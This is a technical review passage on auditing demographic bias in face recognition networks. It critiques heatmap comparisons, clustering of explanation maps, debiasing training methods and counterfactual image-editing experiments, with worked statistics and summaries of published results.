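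The similarity between two average maps is very different when the individual maps have few bright cells. If each face's map has one bright cell, at a random place on a 7 by 7 grid, the averages of two separate sets of N faces have a similarity of about 1 / (1 + 48/N).

| Faces in each average | Similarity, random values in every cell | Similarity, one random bright cell per face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
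| 20 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A similarity of 0.21 could come from a large difference between groups or from small samples of very sparse maps. It could also come from subtracting each map's mean before the comparison, since unrelated maps would then score about zero. *Distill and De-bias* does not give the number of faces when describing the maps, so readers can't tell which explanation applies.

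With 64 women and 64 men, the auditor can get a baseline by repeatedly splitting the women at random into two halves of 32, keeping each person's photographs together, and computing the similarity between the halves' average maps. The comparison between sexes should also use 32 women and 32 men, because smaller samples give lower scores. If two halves of the women typically score 0.96, a score of 0.95 between women and men means the groups hardly differ, while 0.60 means they differ a lot. The auditor should compute a baseline for the men in the same way, since their maps may vary more.

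A baseline also changes how to read the low overlaps, from 0.04 to 0.13, between different people's maps in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*. Those scores come from the brightest 1% of pixels in each map. Two sets of pixels, each scattered at random over 1% of the image, would score about 0.01, so different people's maps overlapped several times more than expected by chance.

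### What a mean hides

Three groups can have the same average map even when the maps for their individual faces follow quite different patterns. In this example, each pair of numbers gives the brightness at the forehead and mouth.

| | Half of the faces | The other half | Mean | Standard deviation in each cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| Group B | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0 |
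| Group C | (0.8, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 |

No face in group A has a heatmap that looks like the group's average. Variation maps like those of Fu and Damer would distinguish group B from the others, but not group A from group C, because they show each cell's variation separately. To tell A from C, the auditor has to check whether the forehead and mouth light up on the same faces.

Real maps can have this problem too. Across the ten people described earlier, eyeglasses accounted for 3.4% of the brightest pixels on average, but only one person's share was within a percentage point of that figure.

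### Clustering the maps before averaging

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with pictures of ships. A network recognised some ships mainly by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average heatmap was brightest at the centre of the image, which identifies none of these parts.

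Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts heatmaps into clusters of similar ones. It computes a heatmap for every image, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, and builds a network that links similar ones. It then looks for groups of heatmaps with many links to each other and few to the rest. The eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links suggest how many clusters there are. If the heatmaps formed four completely separate clusters, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero, so a jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue suggests four clusters. A person then examines the images in each cluster.

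SpRAy found four clusters among an older type of image classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures. In one cluster, the heatmaps were bright on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, they were bright on a photographer's source tag, in upright and in wide pictures. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so an average over all of them would have shown it faintly. The researchers confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag by editing images. Removing the tag weakened the classifier's "horse" answer, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

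SpRAy used a different heatmap method, but an auditor could cluster Grad-CAM maps in the same way. The auditor would cluster both groups' maps together, without using the group labels, and then count how many of each group's faces fall in each cluster. Suppose the maps in one cluster have 0.8 at the forehead and nothing at the mouth, and those in the other have the reverse. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B are in the forehead cluster, group A's average map has 0.56 at the forehead and 0.24 at the mouth, and group B's has the reverse. The averages alone suggest that the network uses the forehead for A and the mouth for B. The clusters show that both patterns occur in both groups, and the auditor can look for what the faces in each cluster share, such as a fringe. The auditor can then use a permutation test by person to check whether the 70% and 30% differ by more than chance.

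The clusters are harder to find with faces than the horse example suggests. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added scores for how well the clusters separate, to make the search more automatic. But in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, and that drawing the clusters by hand on a plot worked better.

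One of their tests used a classifier for blond hair, trained on CelebA images in which hair colour and sex matched 98% of the time. SpRAy should have separated women from men within each hair colour, but it often grouped the images by background colour, and the researchers could not obtain reliable labels even by hand. The test was severe, because each of the rare combinations had only ten images. The background may have been a second shortcut, as Delzer and Bender suggest, since it seems to have correlated with hair colour in their sample. They had no labels for the background, so they could not check how well the classifier did on images that broke that correlation.

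## Does making the groups' maps more alike make a network fairer?

Two research teams treated differences between groups' heatmaps as a cause of unequal errors, and trained face recognition networks to remove those differences. This comes closer to testing the causal claim than comparing heatmaps does. Both teams' networks ended up with more equal error rates across groups. However, neither experiment shows that the change in the maps was the reason, and a third team made a network fairer while the groups' maps became less alike.

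### A student that imitates a teacher trained on men

*Distill and De-bias* starts from the hypothesis that a network will be less biased if it attends to the same parts of every face. To make ArcFace's dissimilar average maps for men and women more alike, the researchers used knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). For gender, the method has three steps:

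1. Train a teacher on photographs of men, whom such networks usually recognise more accurately.
2. Copy the teacher to make a student, and train the student on photographs of women. It learns to identify them while keeping its embedding of each photograph close to the teacher's.
3. Copy that student to make a second one, and train it on everyone, with the first student as its teacher.

In steps 2 and 3, the student minimises

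L = L(identity) + λ × [1 − (f · t) / (‖f‖ ‖t‖)],

where f and t are the student's and teacher's embeddings of the same photograph, and λ sets how much imitation counts. The heatmaps don't appear in this formula. An embedding combines information from the whole face, so two networks could produce similar embeddings while relying on different regions. The published pictures do show more similar maps after training, but the researchers give no new similarity score to compare with the original 0.21.

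The table shows the share of same-person pairs that each ArcFace network accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. One-step distillation skips step 2, so a student trained on everyone learns directly from a teacher trained on men.

| Training | Men | Women | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 84.1% | 4.2 |
| One-step distillation | 75.8% | 78.0% | 2.2 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 75.4% | 76.9% | 1.6 |
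| All three steps | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.2 |

Some gaps differ from the columns by 0.1 because of rounding. The full method nearly closed the gap by making the network less accurate for both groups. It wrongly rejected 19.7% of men's same-person pairs, up from 11.6%, and 20.0% of women's, up from 15.9%. Accuracy fell less at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, where the share of same-person pairs accepted dropped from 94.6% to 92.0% for men and from 92.8% to 91.8% for women. The researchers suggest that imitating a teacher stops the student from learning some gender-specific details. They also note that accuracy fell less than with a method that removes gender information from the embedding.

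At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the full method cut the skin-tone gap from 2.9 points to 0.3, and one-step distillation cut it to 0.5. So the step in which one group's student imitates the other group's teacher added little.

Distillation also changes the amount and order of the data each network is trained on. To separate these effects from the effect of imitation across groups, the researchers could have divided the people at random, trained the teacher on one half and the first student on the other, and then continued as before. If the gap between men and women had narrowed just as much, imitating a network trained on men could not have been the reason. One-step distillation doesn't provide this control, because its teacher was also trained only on men.

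### Training a network to hide race in its maps

Huang and colleagues put the maps into the training itself. Their Gradient Attention Balance Network uses input gradients, not Grad-CAM. For each pixel, the map shows how strongly a tiny change there would affect a score, taking the largest value across the three colour channels. The score is the average difference between the network's highest identity probability and the probabilities of all N people in the training set:

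T = (1/N) Σ (P_max − Pᵢ).

Because the probabilities add up to 1, T equals P_max − 1/N, so the map is the gradient of the highest probability. As with Grad-CAM maps of a probability, a group that the network identifies more confidently can therefore have dimmer maps, unless the maps are rescaled. Huang and colleagues found that confidence differed between races during training.

Their method has three parts:

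- **Map alignment.** A second network sees only the map and guesses the person's race. The recognition network incurs a penalty, −¼ Σ log qₙ, where the q values are the probabilities given to the four races. The penalty is lowest, at about 1.39, when every race gets 25%. It is 3.46 when one race gets 97% and the others 1% each.
- **Guided erasing.** The method covers the most sensitive pixels with rectangles of random size and trains the network on the covered photograph, so that it has to use more of the face.
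- **Confidence balancing.** Another penalty equals the share of faces in a training batch for which the highest probability is at least 70%. It uses neither maps nor race labels.

Huang and colleagues trained 34-layer networks on a racially balanced collection and tested them on RFW. They measured fairness by the spread of the four groups' accuracies, defined as the standard deviation in percentage points.

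| Training | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ArcFace | 96.18% | 94.67% | 93.72% | 93.98% | 1.11 |
| Random erasing | 96.20% | 95.40% | 94.57% | 94.57% | 0.78 |
| Confidence balancing | 96.23% | 95.41% | 94.66% | 95.15% | 0.65 |
| Map alignment | 95.93% | 95.20% | 94.41% | 94.90% | 0.63 |
| Guided erasing | 96.16% | 95.43% | 94.63% | 95.08% | 0.64 |
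| Full method | 95.78% | 95.21% | 94.51% | 94.71% | 0.56 |

The full method halved the spread. Accuracy rose for three groups and fell by 0.4 points for Caucasian faces. But confidence balancing alone achieved most of the reduction and gave higher accuracy than the full method for all four groups.

The confidence-balancing row adds only that penalty to the ordinary network, since the same figures appear in a separate table that varies the 70% threshold. Huang and colleagues say they used the 70% setting in later experiments, but they don't specify whether the map-alignment and guided-erasing rows include the penalty. If those rows do, aligning the maps lowered the spread only from 0.65 to 0.63. If they don't, a penalty that ignores the maps worked about as well as one that aligns them.

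Differences this small could also be noise. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that RFW has about 6,000 pairs per group. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is then about 0.28 points for each group's accuracy and about 0.16 points for the spread across groups. Testing every network on the same pairs makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but differences between training runs add uncertainty.

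The most informative row is random erasing, which lowered the spread from 1.11 to 0.78. Huang and colleagues report that it barely enlarged the sensitive regions on the maps, so a network can evidently become fairer without much change in its average maps.

### A penalty that does more than align maps

The map-alignment penalty can also affect training without changing a map. ArcFace learns to make the angle small between a face's embedding and a reference direction for the correct person, and large for everyone else. In their published formula, Huang and colleagues add the alignment and confidence penalties to the angle for each wrong person:

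cos(θⱼ + alignment penalty + confidence penalty).

An unrelated person might be at 90 degrees from the face, where the cosine is 0. Even the smallest alignment penalty, 1.39 radians or about 79 degrees, increases that angle to 169 degrees, where the cosine is −0.98. The penalty therefore makes wrong people look much less similar to the face during training than they are, even if the maps contain no information about race.

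Researchers could test whether alignment matters by giving the map classifier shuffled race labels. It would soon learn to assign each race a probability of about 25%. The penalty would stay near 1.39 and still shift the angles, but would no longer push the groups' maps together. If the spread still fell as far as before over several training runs, aligning the maps could not be what made the network fairer.

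### Different filters for different groups

Gong, Liu and Jain (2020) took almost the opposite approach in *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier*. They argued that a fair network needs some features shared by all faces and others suited to particular groups, so they gave each racial group its own version of some filters.

The method deliberately makes the network encode groups unequally by multiplying a filter's weights, entry by entry, by a mask for the face's group. Suppose a filter has the weights (2, 1), and the masks for two groups are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The filter becomes (2, 0.5) for the first group and (1, 1) for the second. If the first input rises by 1, the filter's response rises by 2 for the first group and by 1 for the second.

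Each group also has its own weight for every channel. During training, the method merges the groups' masks in any layer where they have become similar enough. A further penalty keeps the embeddings of each person's photographs about as close together in one group as in another.

With a 50-layer network, average accuracy on RFW rose from 94.64% to 95.21%, and no group lost accuracy. The standard deviation of accuracy across groups fell from 0.96 to 0.58. Both figures are calculated by dividing by the number of groups. One table gives the starting value as 1.11 for the same accuracies because it divides by one less than the number of groups, so that figure shouldn't be compared with 0.58.

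Gong and colleagues also ran a control of a kind the alignment studies lack, in which they assigned race labels at random. The spread was 1.03 with random labels, 0.79 with labels estimated by a classifier, and 0.58 with the true labels, so the extra filters helped only when they corresponded to real groups.

This network's Grad-CAM maps varied more between groups than the ordinary network's. Gong and colleagues present this as evidence that the network's parameters vary between groups. They compared the maps by eye, so we don't know how large the difference was. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network must have similar maps for every group to be fair.

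They also tried weighting locations on the face instead of channels, which is closer to what a heatmap displays. They describe this version as reducing bias with some loss of accuracy, but they were comparing its spread of 1.06 with the 1.11 from the other formula. Compared with 0.96, the spread went up, and accuracy fell in all four groups.

Their results also raise a doubt about the baseline in the study by Huang and colleagues. Its four accuracies for ordinary ArcFace match, to two decimal places, figures that Gong and colleagues copied from an earlier paper, so the baseline may come from another team's training run. When Gong and colleagues trained their own 34-layer ArcFace on the same collection, the spread was 1.56, compared with 1.11 for the baseline by the same formula. The two teams' training settings differed in some respects, but the gap of 0.45 between these ordinary networks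 is almost as large as the improvement of 0.55 from the full method.

### More even maps from unchanged filters

*SensitiveLoss*, conversely, counts more uniform average maps as an improvement. But its method adds one layer on top of a finished network and trains only that layer, so the original network's filters do not change.

The new layer learns from triplets of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. Each training batch contains the same number of people from each group. The method selects triplets that the network doesn't yet separate by a wide enough margin, so groups the network recognises poorly tend to supply more of them. In one version, all three photographs come from the same group, which trains the layer to tell similar people apart.

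The researchers measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a network wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on RFW, without the same-group restriction.

| | Caucasian | Indian | African | Asian | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 3.62% | 4.72% | 5.75% | 5.96% | 0.93 |
| With the new layer | 3.02% | 3.29% | 3.99% | 3.83% | 0.40 |

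Every group benefited, unlike in *Distill and De-bias*. Results on DiveFace were less consistent. The error rate fell from 1.26% to 0.60% for Asian women but rose from 0.63% to 0.84% for Caucasian men. For an ArcFace network, the spread across DiveFace's six groups hardly changed, falling by 5% in one version and rising by 5% in the other.

Because the filters were frozen, each one responded to a given photograph as before. A Grad-CAM map multiplies those responses by weights, and only the weights could change. The researchers say their maps show the first filter of a middle block. A map from one filter is a fixed pattern times a single weight, so the new layer could make the map brighter, dimmer or blank, but could not move the bright region. If they combined several filters, the bright region could move, but only because the weights changed. More uniform maps therefore don't show that the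 filters had begun to process the groups' faces more alike.

Researchers have thus presented both more similar and more varied maps as signs that a method worked. *FineFACE* (2024) instead credits fairer attribute classification to maps that include extra detail, such as the contours of facial regions. Serianni and colleagues note that researchers often use heatmaps qualitatively to evaluate methods for reducing bias. Heatmaps used this way are weak evidence unless the researchers say beforehand which change in the maps would count against their method.

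### Fairer decisions with the same maps

The most direct evidence that fairness doesn't require more similar maps comes from methods that adjust only the similarity scores. Linghu and colleagues rescaled the scores of five finished face recognition networks. In one version, they took pairs of different people within each demographic group, computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores, and replaced each new score s with

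s′ = (s − μ) / σ.

Suppose scores for pairs of different people average 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. A threshold of 0.4 is three standard deviations above group A's mean but only two above group B's. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the false match rates are about 0.13% and 2.3%. If the scores are rescaled to standard deviations from each group's mean, a threshold of 3 gives both groups a rate of about 0.13%.

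Most of the rescaling methods made error rates more equal without lowering overall accuracy, but they require knowing each enrolled person's group. The formula above divides every gradient by σ, so it can make a Grad-CAM map brighter or dimmer but cannot change its pattern. If everyone in a group has the same σ, the cosine similarity between two groups' average maps stays the same.

In another example, a comparison method in *Distill and De-bias* deletes the 100 of the embedding's 512 numbers that reveal the most about gender, leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. With the Crystalface network, this cut the gap between men and women from 7.5 points to 1.6, and the accepted share of women's same-person pairs rose from 79.4% to 80.4%. With ArcFace, the same deletion hardly changed the gap.

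### Is alignment a cause or a by-product?

More recent work has looked for a link between fairness and what happens inside a network. *FAIRER* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares how important each parameter is to each group, instead of comparing regions of the face. It estimates this importance as (g × w)², where w is the parameter's value and g is the gradient of the group's classification loss with respect to w. Its training method rewards a network when the two groups' importances are similar in every layer.

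They first trained networks on census data, penalizing only unequal average predictions. As they strengthened the penalty, the gap in predictions between women and men fell from 0.160 to 0.010, and their measure of mismatch between the groups' importances fell from 0.624 to 0.039. Greater similarity inside a network can therefore be a by-product of training it for equal outputs.

Li and colleagues then rewarded alignment directly. Combined with a penalty for unequal outputs, this gave fairer results than the other methods they tested on CelebA, at similar precision, averaged over ten training runs. Without the penalty, rewarding alignment improved fairness only slightly. This is some evidence that alignment has an effect of its own, but the evidence concerns parameters, not heatmaps.

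Fairer outputs don't always come with more similar processing of the groups, either. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) reports 72 experiments with CelebA classifiers trained under fairness penalties of different strengths. In 71 of them, a stronger penalty tended to make it easier to recover the protected attribute, such as "young", from the network's last layer. The networks may have used that information to treat the groups differently in order to even out their predictions.

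*Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* (Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to linking changes in average maps with changes in error rates. The researchers trained a classifier to detect smiles in CelebA photographs selected so that smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie. They then applied several debiasing methods and averaged the heatmaps of people with and without neckties, using two heatmap methods other than Grad-CAM.

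Two of the methods tried to remove the necktie from the network's internal representation, without any explicit fairness goal. The maps became less intense around the necktie, and error rates became more equal between people with and without one, although accuracy fell. These results support the idea that reducing a network's use of an irrelevant cue can make it fairer.

But the size of the change in the maps was a poor guide to fairness. The necktie-removal methods changed the maps most visibly, while a method trained directly for fairness equalised error rates best. Adjusting only the decision threshold did not change the maps at all. The experiment also had an advantage over most face audits. Sztukiewicz and colleagues knew in advance which cue to remove, and it was in a part of the photograph that a smile detector has no reason to use.

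## What evidence would show that a network relies on different features for different groups?

To show that a network relies on different features for different groups, a researcher has to change the faces or the network and measure the effect on the output. Several teams have run such experiments on face models, mostly to explain unequal error rates and without heatmaps. What each experiment can show depends largely on whether it applied the same change to every group.

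### Covering a region

The simplest experiment covers one region, such as the mouth, in every photograph. If f is the network's output, the average drop in group G is

drop(G) = mean over G of [f(x) − f(x with the mouth covered)].

A clear drop supports a sensitivity claim, as in Majumdar and colleagues' experiment with covered eyes and noses.

But unequal drops don't prove that the network uses different rules for different groups. In the earlier two-channel example, the network applied the same rule to both groups, yet covering the mouth caused a drop of 3 for one group and 1 for the other because the first group had more lip colour to remove.

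Covered faces are also unlike most of the photographs that networks learn from. A grey patch over the mouth may activate filters that normally respond to surgical masks or beards. It also contrasts more with some skin tones than with others, so the same patch alters some faces more than others. An auditor can repeat the test with a blurred patch, and again with a patch copied from an average face. If the groups' drops differ only when the patch is grey, the grey patch probably caused the difference.

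### The same change in both groups

A test of unequal encoding has to make the same change to faces in both groups and compare the effects. If x′ is face x after the change, the comparison is a difference of differences:

Δ = mean over A of [f(x′) − f(x)] − mean over B of [f(x′) − f(x)].

Suppose an auditor digitally adds the same lipstick to photographs of people with bare lips and records the average logit for "young" in two networks.

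| | Bare lips | With lipstick | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, group A | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Network 1, group B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Network 2, group A | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Network 2, group B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Network 1 has a Δ of 0 because lipstick adds the same amount to the score in both groups, even though group A scores much higher throughout. Network 2 has a Δ of 0.7, so it encodes lipstick unequally in the two groups.

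The auditor should compare logits, not probabilities. In network 1, adding 0.5 to the logit raises the probability of "young" from 98.2% to 98.9% for a typical face in group A, and from 50% to 62% for one in group B. Measured in probabilities, the same effect looks 17 times as large in group B.

As in the earlier lip-colour examples, both groups should also start from the same level, here bare lips.

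The earlier formula for the difference between two average maps also gives the standard error of Δ, except that s is now how much the effect varies between people. With s = 1 and 100 people per group, the standard error is 0.14, so a Δ of 0.7 would be five standard errors from zero.

### Matching women and men by visible face

Hair is the best-studied case in face recognition, because hairstyles differ so much between women and men. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (Albiero and Bowyer, 2020) started from the known gap that ArcFace, on MORPH, was more likely to make errors for women, because it gave their same-person pairs lower similarity scores than men's and their different-person pairs higher scores.

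Albiero and Bowyer noticed that women's hair covered more of the face than men's did. In everyone's photographs, they hid everything outside the area where at least 10% of the women's photographs showed face. Then, for each woman's photograph, they chose the man's photograph whose visible face overlapped with hers the most.

After this matching, women's same-person scores were as good as men's or slightly better. The network hadn't changed, so this part of the gap came from the photographs. Women's different-person scores were still higher. The researchers suggest this is because women's faces vary less. They needed 187 components to capture 95% of the variation between white women's faces in MORPH, compared with 222 for white men. But in a smaller collection the order was reversed, with 82 for women and 80 for men.

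Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, matched hairstyles more strictly. They dropped everyone who was bald or had facial hair, then paired women's and men's photographs whose hair regions overlapped by at least 80%. The table gives the gap between women's and men's ArcFace scores as d-prime, the distance between the two means divided by the scores' typical standard deviation.

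| MORPH pairs | Gap before matching | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|
| White, same person | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| White, different people | 0.246 | 0.185 |
| Black, same person | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| Black, different people | 0.509 | 0.129 |

The gaps shrank, but few photographs remained after matching. Among white faces, only 684 of 10,941 photographs of women (6%) and 684 of 35,276 photographs of men (2%) were left. To check whether the smaller sample explained the result, Bhatta and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size. For different-person pairs of Black faces, the random subsets had an average gap of 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so the matched gap of 0.129 is almost certainly not due to chance. For white faces, the average was 0.235 and the standard deviation 0.030, so the matched gap of 0.185 is less than two standard deviations below the average.

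The photographs that remain may also be atypical. In a check on 100 clean-shaven men of each race, the software that detected facial hair correctly identified 81 of the white men as clean-shaven, but only 32 of the Black men. Bhatta and colleagues say shadow or variation in skin pigmentation can cause this mistake. The matched sample may therefore leave out many Black men whose skin or lighting is ordinary.

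Both studies show that a network can make unequal errors without encoding groups unequally, because one group's photographs contain less of the face. Neither measured Δ, so neither rules out unequal encoding.

### When hiding the hair helps and when it hurts

*Distill and De-bias* applied the same idea to IJB-C, whose photographs have varied poses and backgrounds. The researchers covered everything outside the face, without matching women to men. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that ArcFace accepted.

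| False match rate | Men, full photo | Men, hair hidden | Women, full photo | Women, hair hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 94.6% | 93.0% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92.2% | 79.4% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 88.4% | 41.2% | 84.1% | 82.1% |

At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, hiding the hair reduced the gap between men and women from about 1.7 percentage points to 0.4. At 1 in 100,000, it changed a lead of about 4 points for men into a lead of 41 points for women. With Crystalface, hiding the hair narrowed the gap at 1 in 10,000 and widened it at 1 in 100,000.

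Hiding the hair and measuring how many genuine pairs fail does not show that ArcFace relies on hair for men and not for women. The measure sets a separate threshold for each sex, and at very low false match rates that threshold depends on the few highest-scoring pairs of different people. If hiding the hair greatly raised the scores of a few pairs of different men, the men's threshold would jump and many pairs of images of the same man would fall below it. This could have been checked by reporting how much the similarity scores themselves changed for each sex.

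### Changing skin tone in real photographs

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested IBM's Watson gender classifier on photographs of parliamentarians from three European and three African countries. The classifier correctly labelled 98.5% of the light-skinned women but only 82.5% of the dark-skinned women. To find out whether skin tone caused the gap, the researchers lightened the dark-skinned faces and darkened the light-skinned ones, changing brightness but not colour.

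Watson's score runs from 0 (female) to 1 (male). Lightening the skin by a simple method changed the score by no more than 0.1 for 87% of the dark-skinned women. With a slower, more realistic method, the figure was 77%. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect.

Their figures allow for a larger effect than that suggests. With the realistic method, the 95% confidence interval for the average change excluded zero, running from 0.003 to 0.071 in size. At 82.5% accuracy, Watson had misclassified about 37 of the 212 dark-skinned women, and lightening corrected nine of those errors, roughly a quarter.

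The problem with probabilities described above affects the comparison between groups. Nearly all the light-skinned women had scores very close to 0, where even a sizeable change in the logit barely changes the probability. We therefore can't tell from the smaller effect of darkening their faces whether Watson responds to skin tone equally in both groups.

Muthukumar and colleagues also looked at hair. Watson correctly labelled about 92% of the dark-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. Editing hair convincingly was too difficult in 2018, so they trained new classifiers and tested them on faces cropped to exclude it. The gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned women remained. One version correctly labelled 80.6% of light-skinned women and 66.3% of dark-skinned women. A classifier can evidently have this gap even when hair is cropped out, but these were different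 classifiers, so the result doesn't rule out that Watson relied on hair.

### Synthetic faces and unwanted beards

Image generators let researchers edit features that are hard to alter in a photograph. A generator turns a list of numbers into a face, and shifting the numbers in a particular direction mostly changes one attribute, such as hair length. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used this method to make 1,000 sets of eight faces. The faces in each set varied in skin tone (light or dark), hair length (short or long) and gender appearance (female or male), and were otherwise meant to be alike.

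Two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, both made more mistakes on women with short hair than on women with long hair. Hair length made a negligible difference for men, and skin tone had no consistent effect. On real photographs of parliamentarians, the same classifiers did worst on dark-skinned women, who more often had short hair.

Balakrishnan and colleagues give beards as a likely reason for their hair result, which otherwise looks like unequal encoding. If long hair pushed everyone's score towards "female" by the same amount, it should have caused more errors on men. But when the researchers lengthened a man's hair, the generator often added a beard as well, probably because many long-haired men in its training photographs had one. A beard pushes the score back towards "male". If the two shifts cancelled out, the men's errors wouldn't change, even if the network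 used the same rule for men and women.

They had anticipated such problems and asked people to rate every image for facial hair, make-up, age and other attributes. They then used logistic regression to estimate each attribute's effect on errors with the others held fixed. However, the regression gave hair length one coefficient for women and men together, so it couldn't detect unequal encoding. That needs an extra term, such as β₃ in

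log-odds("male") = β₀ + β₁ × long hair + β₂ × woman + β₃ × (long hair × woman) + terms for beards and other attributes.

Here β₁ is the effect of long hair on men's scores, β₁ + β₃ is its effect on women's scores, and β₃ is the difference between the two effects. The outcome also has to be the classifier's answer rather than whether that answer is correct, because the same shift towards "female" corrects errors on women and causes errors on men.

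Ratings can't correct for a change that nobody rated. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, and the researchers noticed this only after collecting the ratings.

### The same head turn in six groups

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the method to recognition. They made six versions of each of 100 starting faces, one woman and one man for each of three apparent races (Black, East Asian and white). They then varied pose, lighting, expression and age in the same steps for every version, and formed 48,000 pairs of images. The images did not show real people, so nine people judged whether each pair showed the same individual.

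All three recognition networks made the fewest errors on white faces. When the pose changed, one of them did much worse on Black women. When the lighting changed, errors were fairly even across groups, though another network did worse on Black and East Asian women.

The pose results are the most useful for testing unequal encoding because this generator takes the viewing angle as a setting, so a 30-degree turn is the same change in every group. The human judges showed no difference between groups in how similar they found the pairs, so the turns probably didn't disguise one group more than another. Liang and colleagues report error curves, but one could use the same images to compute Δ directly, as the difference between two groups in how far a 30-degree turn lowers the similarity score.

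Age and expression are harder to equalise. The researchers warn that an attribute can change at different rates for different starting faces, so equal steps in the generator may not produce equally visible changes.

### Newer edited and synthetic sets

Recent studies control the images more tightly. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) degrades synthetic faces in fixed ways, including blur and lower resolution, and compares error rates by race and gender. *GANDiff-FR* (2025) varies pose, lighting and expression in 10,000 synthetic faces, and attributes 42% of the remaining bias to lighting. Both designs can show that the same conditions reduce recognition accuracy more for one group than for another, but neither changes a facial feature such as the hairline.

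The largest set is in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), which has 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups, each placed in 13 everyday scenes. It removed anyone whose reference photograph had an ArcFace similarity of 0.5 or more to another person's. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplicates, but it could hide some of the bias. If ArcFace places one group's embeddings closer together, the rule removes more people from that group, along with some of the pairs most likely to cause false matches.

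Other researchers edit real photographs with newer generators. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) changed the apparent sex of people in 720 CelebA photographs and 632 from Labeled Faces in the Wild. Annotators checked whether the edits had also changed traits such as blond or grey hair. Comparing a classifier's answers for the original and edited photographs shows whether they depend on apparent sex, but not which feature is responsible, because each edit changes many features at once.

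An auditor could use such edits to build a stronger test. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) turns one photograph into versions of different race and gender, with the image editor instructed to keep the background, clothing, pose and expression the same. The auditor could take two of these versions and add the same lipstick to a copy of each. The four resulting pictures would give one value of Δ for each original photograph. Differences in hair, lighting or camera would then be much less likely to explain the result.

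### Changing the network instead of the face

Researchers can also alter a channel inside the network and leave the photograph unchanged. In networks that end in averaging and one linear layer, altering a channel in the last convolutional layer adds no evidence, because each channel's weight there is the same for every face.

The experiment becomes informative in an earlier layer, because the layers above it can respond differently to the same change. In the example of unequal encoding, one more unit of lipstick added 1 to the score on smooth faces and 3 on lined ones. If separate early channels responded to lipstick and to lines, a researcher could copy the lines channel from a smooth face into a lined one and then raise the lipstick channel. If the effect fell from 3 to 1, the lines channel would be the reason for the difference, which edited photographs rarely show so directly.

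But real channels are rarely so easy to identify, and setting one to zero can create a combination of values that no photograph would produce. Replacing the channel's values with their average over many faces is usually a milder change.

For comparison, *Distill and De-bias* also tested deleting numbers from the embedding, the network's final output. Deleting the 100 numbers most informative about race lowered the share of same-person pairs that ArcFace accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 from 88.3% to 87.1% for people with dark skin, and from 91.2% to 91.1% for people with light skin. The deleted numbers therefore seem to have mattered slightly more for recognising people with dark skin, but the experiment doesn't show which facial features they represented.

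### Averaging the faces a system gets wrong

Commercial systems often return only an answer, which rules out both Grad-CAM and changes to the network. Owens, Freiburger and colleagues (2024), in *Face the Facts*, used a method that needs only that answer. They sorted photographs by the answer each system gave, aligned the faces in each set, and averaged them into one composite face.

The study tested four gender classifiers on 1,492 photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. Accuracy ranged from 72.5% for Deepface to 98.4% for Amazon's Rekognition. For Kairos, the composite of Black women labelled as men looked darker-skinned than the composite of those labelled correctly. Face shape and facial hair also seemed to differ between some composites.

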